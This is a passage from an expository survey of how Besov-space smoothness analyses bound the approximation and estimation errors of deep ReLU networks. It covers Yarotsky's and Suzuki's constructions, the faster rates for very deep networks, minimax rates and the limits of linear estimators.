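# Besov-space theory of deep network generalisation: what smoothness analyses can and cannot show

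## Smoothness, Besov spaces and the three sources of a network's error

Besov spaces are families of functions grouped by smoothness. The Soviet mathematician Oleg Besov introduced them in 1959, and they have long been a standard tool of approximation theory and statistics. Simpler measures tend to classify a function as not smooth if it has a single jump. Besov spaces also assign a useful degree of smoothness to functions that are smooth in most places and rough in a few, such as a signal with occasional spikes.

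Since about 2017, researchers have applied Besov spaces to deep learning, particularly to generalisation, which is how well a network performs on examples outside its training data. Some prove theorems about how large a network must be, and how many examples it needs, to reproduce an unknown function of a given smoothness. Others estimate a Besov smoothness from the features inside a trained network and treat the estimate as a sign of good or poor generalisation. The two groups use closely related definitions of smoothness but apply them to different functions.

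### The network and its errors

A deep ReLU network is a function that combines many copies of one simple operation. Each unit in the network takes the outputs x1, …, xN of earlier units and computes

max(0, w1·x1 + … + wN·xN + b),

where the weights w1, …, wN and the offset b are numbers that training adjusts. The function max(0, x) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The units sit in layers, and the final one outputs the weighted sum without taking the maximum. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, measured the size of such a network by its depth, its number of units and its number of weights. Little hangs on the ReLU itself. Yarotsky showed that on a bounded region one can swap it for any other continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces, at the cost of a constant factor in size.

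The theorems mostly concern a regression problem. There are n examples, each a pair (x, y), in which x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 and

y = f(x) + noise.

The target function f is unknown, and the noise averages to zero and is independent of x. The aim is to use the examples alone to produce a function close to f, measured by the squared difference averaged over the distribution of inputs. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this average equals the excess error, which is the expected squared error on a fresh example minus the part that f itself would incur because of the noise.

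R(g) is the expected squared error of a function g on a new example, and Rn(g) is its average squared error on the n training examples. F is the set of functions that an architecture can represent as its weights vary. The excess error of a trained network has three sources.

- **Approximation error** is the smallest value of R(g) − R(f) over all g in F. It remains even with the best possible weights.
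- **Estimation error**, which Jiao and colleagues call statistical error, comes from having only finitely many noisy examples. One can bound it by the largest gap between R(g) and Rn(g) over F.
- **Optimisation error** is the amount by which Rn of the trained network exceeds the smallest value of Rn over F. It comes from training that stops short of the best fit.

The excess error is, on average, at most the approximation error plus twice the estimation error plus the optimisation error. The proof compares the trained network with an arbitrary g in F. Replacing R by Rn for the trained network adds at most one estimation error. The trained network fits the examples as well as g does, up to the optimisation error. Going back from Rn(g) to R(g) adds at most a second estimation error, and choosing the g closest to f then gives the approximation error. The bound is loose because it allows for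 the worst function in F, even if training would never produce it. Jiao and colleagues use a sharper version with the same three errors to obtain fast rates.

Adding weights enlarges F, which lowers the approximation error and raises the bound on the estimation error. Petersen and Zech's textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), describes a network as underfitting while extra weights would still lower the approximation error faster than they raise the bound, and as overfitting beyond the point where the sum of the two is smallest. This account relies on counting weights. When a network has far more weights than examples, such counts can give bounds too weak to be useful, and some authors limit the size of the weights instead.

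Jiao and colleagues describe a large class of analyses that set the third error to zero, which amounts to assuming that training finds the best fit. Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of Deep ReLU Network for Learning*, makes this assumption openly and calls the resulting guarantee an "ideal" bound. Approximation theorems are even further from practice. Welper (2024), in *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks*, points out that these theorems rely on hand-picked weights, so it remains unclear what a network achieves when an ordinary training method chooses them.

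### Hölder, Sobolev and Besov smoothness

The achievable approximation error depends on how smooth f is, so the theorems need a scale of smoothness. The simplest is Hölder smoothness. For β between 0 and 1, f has Hölder smoothness β if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y|^β for all x and y. For larger β, the derivatives of f up to the whole-number part of β must be bounded, and the highest-order ones must satisfy the same condition with the fractional part of β as the exponent. Because the condition must hold for every pair of points, a single jump excludes a function from every Hölder space.

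Sobolev spaces measure the size of a function and its derivatives by a kind of average instead of by the value at the worst point. The L^p norm of a function g is (∫|g(x)|^p dx)^(1/p). With p = 1 this is the average size of g on the unit cube. As p grows, the places where g is large count for more, until at p = ∞ only the largest value matters. A function belongs to the Sobolev space of order k if the function and its derivatives up to order k all have finite L^p norm. Yarotsky worked with the strictest case, p = ∞. Functions with jumps are still excluded from Sobolev spaces of order 1 or higher for every p, because the derivative of a jump is not an ordinary function.

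Besov spaces define smoothness without derivatives, by measuring how much a function f changes under a small shift h. The first difference is f(x + h) − f(x), the second is f(x + 2h) − 2f(x + h) + f(x), and the r-th comes from applying the first difference r times. The modulus of smoothness of order r, written ω(f, t), is the largest L^p norm of the r-th difference over all shifts of length at most t. The faster the modulus falls as t goes to zero, the smoother the function.

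Higher-order differences are necessary because first differences reach a ceiling. Friz and Seeger (2021), in *Besov rough path analysis*, prove that for p of at least 1, a function on an interval whose first-order modulus shrinks faster than t must be constant. First differences therefore cannot separate degrees of smoothness above 1. Suzuki takes r to be the first whole number above s, and places f in the Besov space with indices s, p and q if its L^p norm is finite and the quantity

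( ∫ (t^(−s) · ω(f, t))^q dt/t )^(1/q)

is finite too, with t running from 0 to ∞. For q = ∞ one takes the largest value of t^(−s) · ω(f, t) instead, and the condition is then simply that ω(f, t) stays below a constant times t^s.

The index s is the degree of smoothness. In *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2003) describe functions in the space as having "s derivatives in L^p", where s need not be a whole number. The index p determines how heavily a few rough places count against a function, so *Spatially inhomogeneous linear inverse problems with possible singularities* (2012) treats it as a measure of spatial homogeneity. The index q makes finer distinctions, which matter mostly in borderline cases.

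Hölder and Sobolev spaces are special cases of Besov spaces. Setting p = q = ∞ gives the Hölder space when s is not a whole number, and setting p = q = 2 gives the Sobolev space with p = 2 when s is a whole number. Suzuki also notes that every function in a Besov space is continuous if s exceeds d/p. With 100 input coordinates and p = 1, s would have to exceed 100. Below this threshold, the space can contain discontinuous functions. A ReLU network is always continuous, so it cannot uniformly approximate a function with a jump, and theorems for this regime have to measure average error.

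### A step function, worked two ways

Take the function on [0, 1] that is 0 up to the midpoint and 1 from there on. Shift it by h and subtract. The difference is 1 on an interval of length h next to the jump and 0 everywhere else, so the integral of its p-th power is h and its L^p norm is h^(1/p). The largest value over shifts up to t gives

ω(f, t) = t^(1/p).

The ratio t^(1/p) / t^s stays bounded as t shrinks only if s is at most 1/p. The step function therefore has smoothness 1/p, which is 1/2 when p = 2 and 1 when p = 1. It has none when p = ∞, which agrees with the Hölder result. The smoothness varies with p because a smaller p gives less weight to a large change over a short interval.

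The value of q matters at the endpoint s = 1/p. Friz and Seeger show that the step function belongs to the space with s = 1/p when q = ∞. It does not belong when q is finite, because the integral in the definition becomes the integral of dt/t near zero, which diverges. For finite q, the integral also diverges for any other function with a jump.

*Approximations in Besov Spaces and Jump Detection of Besov Functions* (2024) contains a more general version of the single-step result, for bounded functions of bounded variation, meaning functions whose total up-and-down movement is finite. If such a function never exceeds M in size, the p-th power of an absolute difference is at most (2M)^(p−1) times that difference, and the integral of the absolute difference is at most h times the total variation. Combining these bounds and taking the p-th root gives h^(1/p) again.

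Wavelets lead to the same number and show more clearly what p does. A wavelet expansion writes a function as a sum of small localised waves. On level j each wave is about 2^(−j) wide, and about 2^j of them fit on [0, 1]. To test for Besov smoothness, we add up the p-th powers of the coefficients on each level, take the p-th root, and multiply by 2^(j(s + 1/2 − 1/p)) to get the level's weighted size. The index q determines how the levels are combined. *On the usefulness of Meyer wavelets for deconvolution and density estimation* (2009) uses this form of the definition. If the waves are short and localised, only the few that straddle the step function's jump contribute on each fine level, with coefficients of about 2^(−j/2). The weighted size of level j is then about 2^(j(s − 1/p)), which again stays bounded only for s up to 1/p.

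A small p admits functions with a few large coefficients on each level. *Near optimal thresholding estimation of a Poisson intensity on the real line* (2008) says that Besov spaces model sparse signals of this kind when p < 2, and typically model dense signals, with many coefficients of modest size, when p > 2. This sparsity is a more reliable sign than the value of s that a function is unevenly smooth, meaning smooth in most places and rough in a few. Besov smoothness also determines how fast the error falls when one keeps only the largest terms of an expansion, and *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) treats Besov spaces as the natural setting for approximation for this reason.

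Lowering p has limited benefit. Daubechies and colleagues note that in one dimension, a function with a single jump can have arbitrarily high s if p is small enough, well below 1. In the plane, a function that jumps along a smooth curve reaches at most smoothness 1, at p = 1. They conclude that Besov spaces are not the best scale for functions with such edges, and that other expansions represent these functions with fewer terms.

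### Worst cases, linear estimators and dimension

The statistical theorems compare networks with the best that any method could do. A method's worst case over a class of functions, such as all those with Besov norm at most 1, is its largest expected squared error on any function in the class. The minimax error is the smallest worst case that any method achieves, and the minimax rate is the speed at which this error shrinks as n grows. The minimax standard is pessimistic. *General empirical Bayes wavelet methods and exactly adaptive minimax estimation* reports estimators that converge faster than the minimax rate on compact subsets of many Besov spaces, and calls minimax risks "quite conservative" as a measure of how those estimators perform.

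A linear estimator predicts the value at a point x with a weighted sum of the observed outputs y1, …, yn. The weights may depend on the inputs in any way, but not on the outputs. Kernel ridge regression, smoothing splines and local averaging with fixed windows are all linear estimators. A linear estimator cannot use the outputs to detect a jump in the function and average over a narrower window near it. Wavelet shrinkage can make a similar adjustment, because it computes coefficients from the data and shrinks or discards the small ones.

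For some classes, using only linear methods barely increases the error. According to the review *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012), Pinsker showed in 1980 that the best linear method asymptotically matches the minimax error over ellipsoids, which include standard Sobolev classes with p = 2. But Donoho and Johnstone proved in *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage* (1998) that no linear method attains even the minimax rate over Besov classes with p below 2. Their result predates the work on deep networks by two decades and is why comparisons between networks and kernel methods so often use Besov spaces.

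The curse of dimensionality is the rapid growth in the data or parameters needed to solve a problem as d increases. A grid with ten points per coordinate has 10^d points, and if f is only known to be mildly smooth, its values in one cell give little information about distant cells. The minimax rate over an ordinary Besov class, n^(−2s/(2s + d)), has d in the exponent. With s = 1, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many examples when d = 1, a million times as many when d = 10, and 10^51 times as many when d = 100. Only stronger assumptions about f can avoid this growth, because no method can beat the minimax rate over the whole class.

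### Two questions that share a word

In the first line of work, smoothness is a property of the target function on the raw inputs. Yarotsky began this line for deep ReLU networks in a 2016 paper, revised in 2017, that gave approximation bounds for Sobolev functions. Suzuki extended the work to Besov spaces in 2018 and added estimation bounds. Mhaskar, Micchelli and others had obtained related approximation results in the 1990s, but for activation functions other than the ReLU. Recent work includes *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026), which gives near-optimal approximation rates for functions whose smoothness differs between input directions.

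Elisha and Dekel (2017) began the second line of work with *Function space analysis of deep learning representation layers*, which studies a different function. They took a trained image classifier and placed the class labels at the corners of a simplex, so that all labels are equally far apart. The function f0 maps an image's pixels to its label. For each layer k, the label function fk maps the layer's feature vector for an image to that image's label. They expected f0 to be rough in general, and argued that a well-performing network makes the label function smoother from layer to layer.

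Suzuki's theorems assume that the unknown target function has smoothness s, which does not depend on the choice of network. The smoothness of a hidden layer's label function depends on the network's weights and changes during training, and researchers can only estimate it from a finite set of examples. The label function of a late layer can be smooth even when the target function is very rough on pixels. A theorem that assumes s therefore does not apply directly to a smoothness index measured in a hidden layer.

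The numbers are also on different scales. Elisha and Dekel's index α compares changes in the label function with the volume of a region, while the classical s compares them with a length. In a space of d features, the volume of a cube is its side to the power d, so α corresponds to s/d. If the regions were cubes, an α of 0.2 in a layer with 200 features would correspond to a classical s of roughly 40. In practice the regions are not cubes, because a decision tree cuts the feature space to suit the data, and the integrability index falls as α rises. The step function's classical smoothness is at most 1/2 when p = 2, but its smoothness on the α scale has no upper limit, because the tree can cut exactly at the jump.

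## How well networks can approximate Besov functions

Approximation theorems bound the worst-case error over a class of functions, such as all f with Besov norm at most 1. To prove such a bound, one constructs suitable network weights for every f in the class. The constructions for Besov functions start from a small network that computes x² to high accuracy.

### Squares from sawtooth functions

The output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so it can never equal x² on an interval. To get close, Yarotsky starts from a "tooth" function g on [0, 1], which rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Three ReLU units produce it:

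g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2) + 2·max(0, x − 1).

Feeding the output of g into a second copy of g doubles the number of teeth, because the inner function covers [0, 1] twice, once rising and once falling. A chain of k copies gives a sawtooth g_k with 2^(k−1) teeth and uses only about 3k units.

Now join up the points of the parabola x² at spacing h = 2^(−k) with straight lines, and call the result Pk. Each line lies above the parabola by at most h²/4, with the largest gap at its midpoint. Halving the spacing corrects the function at all these midpoints. The parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so the correction is the same on every interval, namely a triangle of height 4^(−k). Side by side, these triangles are exactly the sawtooth gk divided by 4^k. Starting from the single line P0(x) = x, this gives

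Pk(x) = x − g1(x)/4 − g2(x)/4^2 − … − gk(x)/4^k.

Each extra step divides the error by four, and ten steps bring it to about 2.4 × 10^(−7) with a few dozen units. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one corner to the graph, so producing P10 would take 1,023 units. Yarotsky proves a similar limit for any twice continuously differentiable function that is not a straight line. A network with H hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2H)) units to approximate such a function to error ε.

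Width can replace some of the depth. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) uses a version of the construction in which a layer whose width is a small multiple of 2^k computes k successive sawtooth functions at once, and L such layers reach the accuracy of kL steps.

### From squares to bumps

Multiplication follows from the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2,

which takes three copies of the squaring network. The number of units again grows only like log(1/ε). Yarotsky also arranges for the output to be exactly zero whenever x or y is zero. The final networks add up thousands of localised pieces, and without this property each piece would contribute a small error everywhere. To multiply more than two numbers, one multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on.

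Yarotsky used these products to approximate Taylor polynomials. His construction places a grid over the cube with M + 1 points per coordinate. At each grid point, it multiplies the Taylor polynomial of f of degree s − 1 by a bump that falls to zero before the neighbouring grid points, then it sums the results. If the derivatives of f up to order s are bounded, the error is of order M^(−s). An error of ε therefore requires about ε^(−d/s) grid points, and the multiplications increase the network's size by a further factor of log(1/ε). Only the coefficients in the final sum depend on f, so the rest of the network acts as a fixed set of basis functions.

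Suzuki swapped the Taylor polynomials for cardinal B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. The B-spline of degree m comes from taking a box function, equal to 1 on [0, 1] and 0 elsewhere, and smoothing it m times by convolution with the same box. One round of smoothing gives a triangle on [0, 2], and two give a rounded bump on [0, 3]. The general formula is

B(x) = (1/m!) · Σ (−1)^i · C(m+1, i) · max(0, x − i)^m,

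where i runs from 0 to m + 1 and C(m+1, i) is the binomial coefficient. Each term is the m-th power of the output of one ReLU unit, which the multiplication network can supply. (For the triangle, m = 1 and no multiplication is necessary.) To the right of the bump the exact terms cancel, but the approximate powers leave a small remainder. Suzuki subtracts it and clips the result, so that the network's bump is exactly zero outside its proper region. A bump in d dimensions is the product of d one-dimensional ones. The complete subnetwork has a fixed width of 6dm(m + 2) + 2d, which is 500 for ten inputs and m = 2, and a depth of order log(1/ε).

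### Choosing N bumps

Shrinking the bump by a factor of 2^j and shifting it gives the level-j bumps. Each is about 2^(−j) wide, and roughly 2^(jd) of them cover the cube. Every Besov function is an infinite sum of these bumps across all levels, and, as with wavelets, its Besov norm is equivalent to a weighted sum of the sizes of the coefficients. Approximating the function with a finite sum then requires choosing which N terms to keep.

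Following a method from the approximation theorist Dinh Dũng, Suzuki keeps all the bumps on the coarse levels, up to the level with about N of them. On each finer level, he keeps only a limited number, in places that depend on f, and this number shrinks geometrically from level to level. He stops after a number of levels proportional to log N, and the total number of bumps is still of order N.

Let L^r be the norm that measures the error (this r has nothing to do with the order of differences in the definition of Besov spaces), and let (a)+ mean a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Suzuki's theorem is that if

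s > d(1/p − 1/r)+,

then a ReLU network with N bumps approximates every function in the unit ball of the Besov space with L^r error at most a constant times N^(−s/d). The network consists of N subnetworks side by side, each with about log N layers, so it has on the order of N log N nonzero weights. Statements of the result usually ignore the logarithm and speak of N parameters.

The condition on s ensures that f has a finite L^r norm. If s falls below d(1/p − 1/r), the space contains functions whose L^r norm is infinite, and no network can approximate them with finite L^r error. At the borderline s = d(1/p − 1/r), Ali and Nouy (2020) show in *Approximation of Smoothness Classes by Deep Rectifier Networks* that ReLU networks still achieve every approximation exponent below s/d, provided the fine index q is small enough. Their result also covers domains more general than the cube.

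### Why a fixed basis does worse

A step function shows the benefit of fitting the bumps to f. Suppose that f jumps from 0 to 1 at some unknown point of [0, 1]. With N bumps of equal width, the approximation is wrong on an interval of length about 1/N, so the L² error is about N^(−1/2). If we can choose the bumps after seeing f, we need only a few on each level, next to the jump. After J levels, the approximation is wrong only on an interval of length 2^(−J), so the error falls exponentially in the number of bumps.

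Choosing a better fixed basis would not close the gap. If [0, 1] is divided into 2N equal intervals, the 2N functions that each equal 1 on one interval and 0 elsewhere are orthogonal, with squared L² norm 1/(2N). Because they are orthogonal and equal in norm, projecting them onto the span of any N basis functions retains, on average, at most half of their squared norm. At least one of them is therefore at a distance of 1/(2√N) or more from that span. All 2N functions belong to a Besov ball of fixed radius with s = 1, p = 1 and q = ∞. No fixed basis can therefore achieve an error rate better than N^(−1/2) on that ball, whereas Suzuki's theorem gives networks a rate of N^(−1).

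The general statement concerns the linear width of the class, which is the smallest worst-case L^r error of any linear method whose outputs lie in an N-dimensional space. Suzuki quotes a lower bound due to Jan Vybíral. When p < r ≤ 2, the linear width is at least of order

N^(−s/d + 1/p − 1/r).

The same bound holds even with the best possible coefficients, as long as the N basis functions stay fixed. For p of 2 or more and sufficiently smooth functions, that second bound drops to N^(−s/d), so a fixed basis with well-chosen coefficients is no longer provably worse. Choosing the basis helps mainly when p is small, that is, when the functions are unevenly smooth.

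It can be large. The table uses d = 10, s = 6 and p = 1, with error measured in L². Its last row gives a faster rate for very deep networks, which is discussed later.

| Method | Error | Growth in N that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| N fixed basis functions | N^(−0.1) at best | 1,024-fold |
| N bumps chosen to suit f | N^(−0.6) | 3.2-fold |
| Narrow, deep network with N weights | N^(−1.2) | 1.8-fold |

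Constants are missing from the table, and they can grow exponentially with d.

Splines and wavelets with freely chosen terms also reach the rate N^(−s/d), so the rate is not unique to neural networks. Suzuki obtains it by constructing a network that imitates these methods, and calls the derivation "rather standard". The theorem shows that a ReLU network does at least as well as the best classical method of this kind, up to logarithmic factors. It does not show whether depth can do better.

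### Doubling the exponent

It can, at least if weights are exact real numbers. Consider a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with width W and L hidden layers. For such networks one can reach an error of order

(WL)^(−2s/d).

The number of weights N is of order W²L. If the depth is fixed and the width grows, WL is about √N and the error is N^(−s/d) again. If the width is fixed and the depth grows, the error is N^(−2s/d).

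Yunfei Yang and Jun Fan trace the history of the approximation rate in *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*. Between 2020 and 2022, Zuowei Shen, Jianfeng Lu and their co-authors proved the rate, up to logarithmic factors, for functions that are smooth in the strict sense p = ∞. In 2023 Jonathan Siegel extended it for networks of fixed width to Besov spaces, including the case where the error norm is stricter than the smoothness norm. Yang then obtained the full trade-off between width and depth. In May 2026 Yang and Fan extended the rate to functions whose smoothness varies with direction and to functions with mixed smoothness.

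Yarotsky's 2016 paper gives an early hint of what makes this possible. It approximates a function f on [0, 1] with slope at most 1, starting with a coarse interpolation. The small deviation left on each interval is close to one of a limited number of zigzag shapes. The network computes each shape once and connects each interval to the shape that fits, so the connections themselves store information about f. With only six layers, this reduces the network size needed for error ε by a factor of log(1/ε) compared with plain interpolation.

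The later constructions store information in the binary digits of the weights. The idea is easiest to see for the same class of functions with d = 1 and s = 1. Cut [0, 1] into M equal blocks, and each block into M cells of width 1/M². Round the value of f at the start of each cell down to a multiple of 1/M². Because the slope is at most 1, the rounded value changes by −1, 0 or +1 steps from one cell to the next. The M changes within a block can therefore be written as M three-valued digits in the expansion of a single number. Each block then needs only two weights, one for the starting value and one for the changes.

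Given an input x, the network finds the block and cell containing x and retrieves the block's two numbers. To read each digit of the string, it multiplies the number encoding the string by 3, uses steep ReLU ramps to determine whether the whole part is 0, 1 or 2, subtracts the whole part and passes on the remainder. The starting value plus the changes up to x's cell gives f(x) to within about 1/M². Reading M digits takes on the order of M layers of constant width, so about M weights give an error of order M^(−2), compared with order M^(−1) using bumps. Because the ramps are continuous, the network can misplace inputs very close to a cell boundary. These inputs hardly affect an average error, but a uniform bound needs extra work.

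This exponent is the best possible. Suppose we divide the cube into about ε^(−d/s) cells and place a bump of height about ε in each, pointing up or down. Every pattern of ups and downs gives a function in the class (up to a constant), so a network architecture that approximates the whole class must be able to reproduce every pattern. An architecture's VC dimension is the largest number of points at which it can produce every pattern of signs. For ReLU networks this is at most of order W²L² log(WL), so the error is at least of order (W²L² log(WL))^(−s/d). Siegel proved a bound of this kind for Besov spaces and average errors, and it matches the upper bound up to a logarithm. Yarotsky had shown earlier that networks whose depth grows only like a power of log(1/ε) cannot improve on the exponent s/d, so the doubled exponent requires much deeper networks.

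### What the faster rate costs

The digit construction needs extremely precise weights. For an error of 10^(−6), M is 1,000, and a single weight must hold 1,000 three-valued digits. That takes about 1,585 bits, while a double-precision number has 53 significant bits.

A counting argument shows that any construction faces the same problem. Specifying a function in the class to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/s) bits. A fixed architecture with N weights of b bits each stores Nb bits, so its worst-case error is at least of order (Nb)^(−s/d). Reaching N^(−2s/d) therefore requires b to grow at least in proportion to N. If b is constant or grows like log N, the error can fall no faster than N^(−s/d), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent s/d in Suzuki's theorem is thus the relevant one for networks on real hardware, since the doubled exponent requires weights of unlimited precision.

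The second drawback is instability. In the digit construction, a tiny change in f can push a value across a rounding threshold and change a leading digit, which moves the weight by a large fraction of its range. Two almost identical functions can therefore need very different weights. This drawback is also unavoidable. Ali and Nouy recall a 1989 result by Ronald DeVore and co-authors that any method whose parameters depend continuously on f has an exponent of at most s/d.

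The proof takes N + 1 separate bumps of height about N^(−s/d) and considers all combinations of them in which the largest coefficient has size 1. These combinations form a sphere of dimension N. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from this sphere to N weights must assign the same weights to some function f and to −f. The network then has the same output for both, so its error on one of them is at least the size of f, which is about N^(−s/d).

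DeVore, Hanin and Petrova discuss this instability in their survey of neural network approximation. The stable width is a stricter notion that also limits how much the weights can change when the function changes, and how much the function can change when the weights do. It gives the same exponent, s/d, for Besov classes. An algorithm that adjusts weights in small steps is likely to have trouble with a target whose weights change this abruptly, though none of these results is about training.

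### Rough functions that networks approximate well

The theorems so far show that smoothness implies good approximation. Gribonval, Kutyniok and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Spaces of Deep Neural Networks*, examine the converse. They define function spaces by approximation rate. In the simplest form, a function belongs to the space of order α if networks with n nonzero weights approximate it with error at most a constant times n^(−α). They prove that these are linear spaces with a quasi-norm (a weaker form of norm), and that allowing skip connections, which pass a signal past one or more layers, does not change the spaces.

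Membership of such a space does not imply Besov smoothness if the network depth is unlimited. Gribonval and colleagues show that, no matter how large α is, the space of order α is not contained in any Besov space of positive smoothness.

The sawtooth functions make it possible to write down an example. The formula for x² used the sum of gk(x)/4^k. Replace 1/4 by a number c closer to 1:

F(x) = c·g1(x) + c²·g2(x) + c³·g3(x) + …

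With c = 1/2 this is the Takagi function, which is continuous but has no derivative anywhere. With c = 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, F is rougher, with smoothness 0.1. Lowering p does not increase this value, because F is equally rough everywhere. But a network that computes the first K terms needs only on the order of K units, and the error from dropping the rest is proportional to c^K. Adding ten terms therefore halves the error. The approximation in Suzuki's theorem, which uses only the smoothness of F, would need 1,024 times as many bumps for the same reduction.

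When depth is limited, a good approximation rate implies some smoothness, but less as networks get deeper. For functions of one variable, Gribonval and colleagues show that an approximation rate α with L layers, counting the output layer, guarantees a Besov smoothness of α divided by ⌊L/2⌋, as long as this value is below 2 and the Besov space has a suitably small p. For example, a rate of 5 with ten layers guarantees only smoothness 1.

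Besov smoothness is therefore sufficient but not necessary for good approximation by deep networks, so a function that a deep network represents well need not be smooth. These results also concern only representation and do not establish how many examples it would take to learn a function such as F.

### Complexity of computation as an alternative to smoothness

F is easy for a network to approximate because a short calculation produces it. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, a June 2026 paper by Anastasis Kratsios and co-authors, builds a general theory on this observation. It represents a function by a circuit that computes it to within ε using elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, maximum and square root. The main theorem replaces each operation with a small network and connects these networks as in the circuit. The resulting network computes the function to within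 2ε, and explicit formulas bound its depth, width and number of nonzero weights in terms of the circuit. The theorem assumes at least one activation function that is not piecewise linear, so a pure ReLU network needs separate treatment.

For Besov classes, the theory does not improve the rate. The best circuit for a typical member of the class is a sum of about ε^(−d/s) splines, which again gives N^(−s/d). The theory helps with individual functions that can be computed in few steps. The paper's best example is finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a graph of k points, given the lengths of the direct links. There are k(k − 1)/2 inputs, and the outputs change no faster than the inputs. A bound based only on that rate of change gives a network size of order ε^(−ck²), for some constant c. But a standard algorithm solves the problem with about k³ additions and minimums,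 which a ReLU network can carry out exactly, since min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y).

Another example in the paper is less convincing as a criticism of Besov spaces. It compares the square root function on [0, 1] with a typical path of Brownian motion. Both have Hölder smoothness of about 1/2, and the paper argues that measures of regularity, including Besov smoothness, cannot distinguish them. It gives a size of order ε^(−2) for both under the classical theory, and of order ε^(−1) for the square root under the new one.

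But the square root is rough only at 0, and the Besov scale captures this difference from the Brownian path while the Hölder scale does not. The calculation we used for the step function gives the square root Besov smoothness 1/2 + 1/p, while the Brownian path has smoothness 1/2 for every finite p. With p = 1, the square root has smoothness 3/2, and by Suzuki's theorem about ε^(−2/3) bumps are then enough for a uniform error of ε, which is fewer than the new theory predicts.

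The shortest-path example does show a real limitation of smoothness bounds. A bound for a whole smoothness class has to cover its most complicated members, and the functions people want networks to learn may be much simpler. But the complexity bound is useful only to someone who knows a short circuit for the target function or has reason to think one exists, and nobody has written one down for image recognition.

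### Finding the weights

All of these constructions require full knowledge of f. Yarotsky's weights contain the derivatives of f at the grid points. Suzuki's contain its spline coefficients, and the choice of fine bumps depends on which coefficients matter. A learner has only a finite number of noisy values of f.

Even with unlimited data, an existence theorem would not show how to find the weights. The training error is generally not a convex function of the weights, and Jiao and colleagues point out that reaching a point where the gradient vanishes does not by itself bound the distance to the best fit. Most of the possible connections in Suzuki's network are also zero, and the proof does not help a learner find which ones. Yang and Fan's fully connected networks avoid this search, but reaching their faster rate at fixed width would require weights with very long strings of significant digits.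 In the example with M = 1,000, the last digit of a string changes the weight by about 3^(−1000), far too little for gradient descent in ordinary arithmetic to register.

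## How much data the theory says is needed

A learner who sees only n noisy values of f must choose the number of bumps N to balance approximation error against estimation error. Suzuki works out the best balance for Besov functions.

In his setting, the inputs are random points of the cube and the noise is Gaussian. The target function has Besov norm at most 1 and never exceeds a fixed bound F in size. The learner considers every network that has the width and depth of the bump construction and at most S nonzero weights, cuts off its outputs at F and −F, and picks the one with the smallest squared error on the examples. Suzuki proves that if s > d(1/p − 1/2)+, the right choice of N gives an expected squared error of at most a constant times

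n^(−2s/(2s + d)) · (log n)².

### Balancing the two errors

Suppose first that the learner chooses from a finite list of M functions. Let g* be the function on the list closest to f, and ĝ the one that fits the examples best. Because ĝ fits at least as well as g*, expanding the squares gives

average of (ĝ − f)² ≤ average of (g* − f)² + 2 · average of noise · (ĝ − g*),

where the averages run over the n examples. If ĝ were a fixed function at root-mean-square distance D from g*, the last average would be a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σD/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The learner picks ĝ after seeing the noise, so the proof has to allow for the largest of M such variables, which is about D · σ · √(2 log M / n). The noise can therefore favour a wrong function only in proportion to its distance from g*. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality for the distance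 between ĝ and f gives a squared error of order

(approximation error)² + σ² · log M / n.

Network weights vary continuously, so the real list is infinite. The proof replaces it with a finite one, chosen so that every permitted network lies within δ of some function on the list. The smallest possible length of such a list is the covering number. Suzuki bounds it by rounding the weights to a fine grid. A rounding error in one weight can grow by a factor of up to B(W + 1) in each layer it passes through, where W is the width and B ≥ 1 is the largest weight allowed, so deeper networks need a finer grid. The logarithm of the covering number comes to at most

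2SL · log(L · B · (W + 1)/δ).

In the bump construction, S is of order N log N, the depth L is of order log N, and B grows like a power of N. With δ = 1/n, the estimation error is therefore about N/n, up to logarithms. (Multiplied out, Suzuki's bound seems to give three logarithms where his theorem has two, which makes no difference to the exponent.) Adding the squared approximation error gives a total of

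N^(−2s/d) + N/n.

The two terms are equal when N = n^(d/(2s + d)), and each is then n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

With d = 10, s = 6 and a million examples, this gives about 530 bumps and a squared error of around 5 × 10^(−4), before constants, which are very large. For these values, Suzuki's formula gives each bump a subnetwork of width 3,800, which means up to 14 million weights per layer. All 530 bumps together need more than seven billion weights per layer, which makes the error bound far too large to be useful. The theorem describes how the error shrinks as n grows, but gives no usable estimate of its size for a particular n.

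This is the minimax exponent, so no method can improve on it. We can see why from the patterns of up-and-down bumps that limited the approximation rate. With cells of side h, the bumps have height about h^s and each cell contains about n·h^d examples. Averaging those examples reduces the noise to about σ/√(n·h^d). When h = n^(−1/(2s + d)), the remaining noise is about as large as the bump, so any method will get the bump's direction wrong in a substantial fraction of the cells. These mistakes add about h^(2s) = n^(−2s/(2s + d)) to the squared error. Suzuki's guarantee matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

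### Spikes and linear estimators

Linear estimators do not achieve this rate when p is below 2. The simplest case is d = 1 with s = p = q = 1. Up to a constant factor in the norm, this class contains arbitrarily narrow spikes of height 1 at any position.

Suppose there are a million examples, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the spike is 0.001 wide. The spike could be in any of 1,000 windows, each with about 1,000 examples. The average output in a window has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the spike stands out by about 30 standard deviations. A method that can adapt to the outputs keeps the average in that window and sets the other 999 to zero, which gives a squared error of about 10^(−6).

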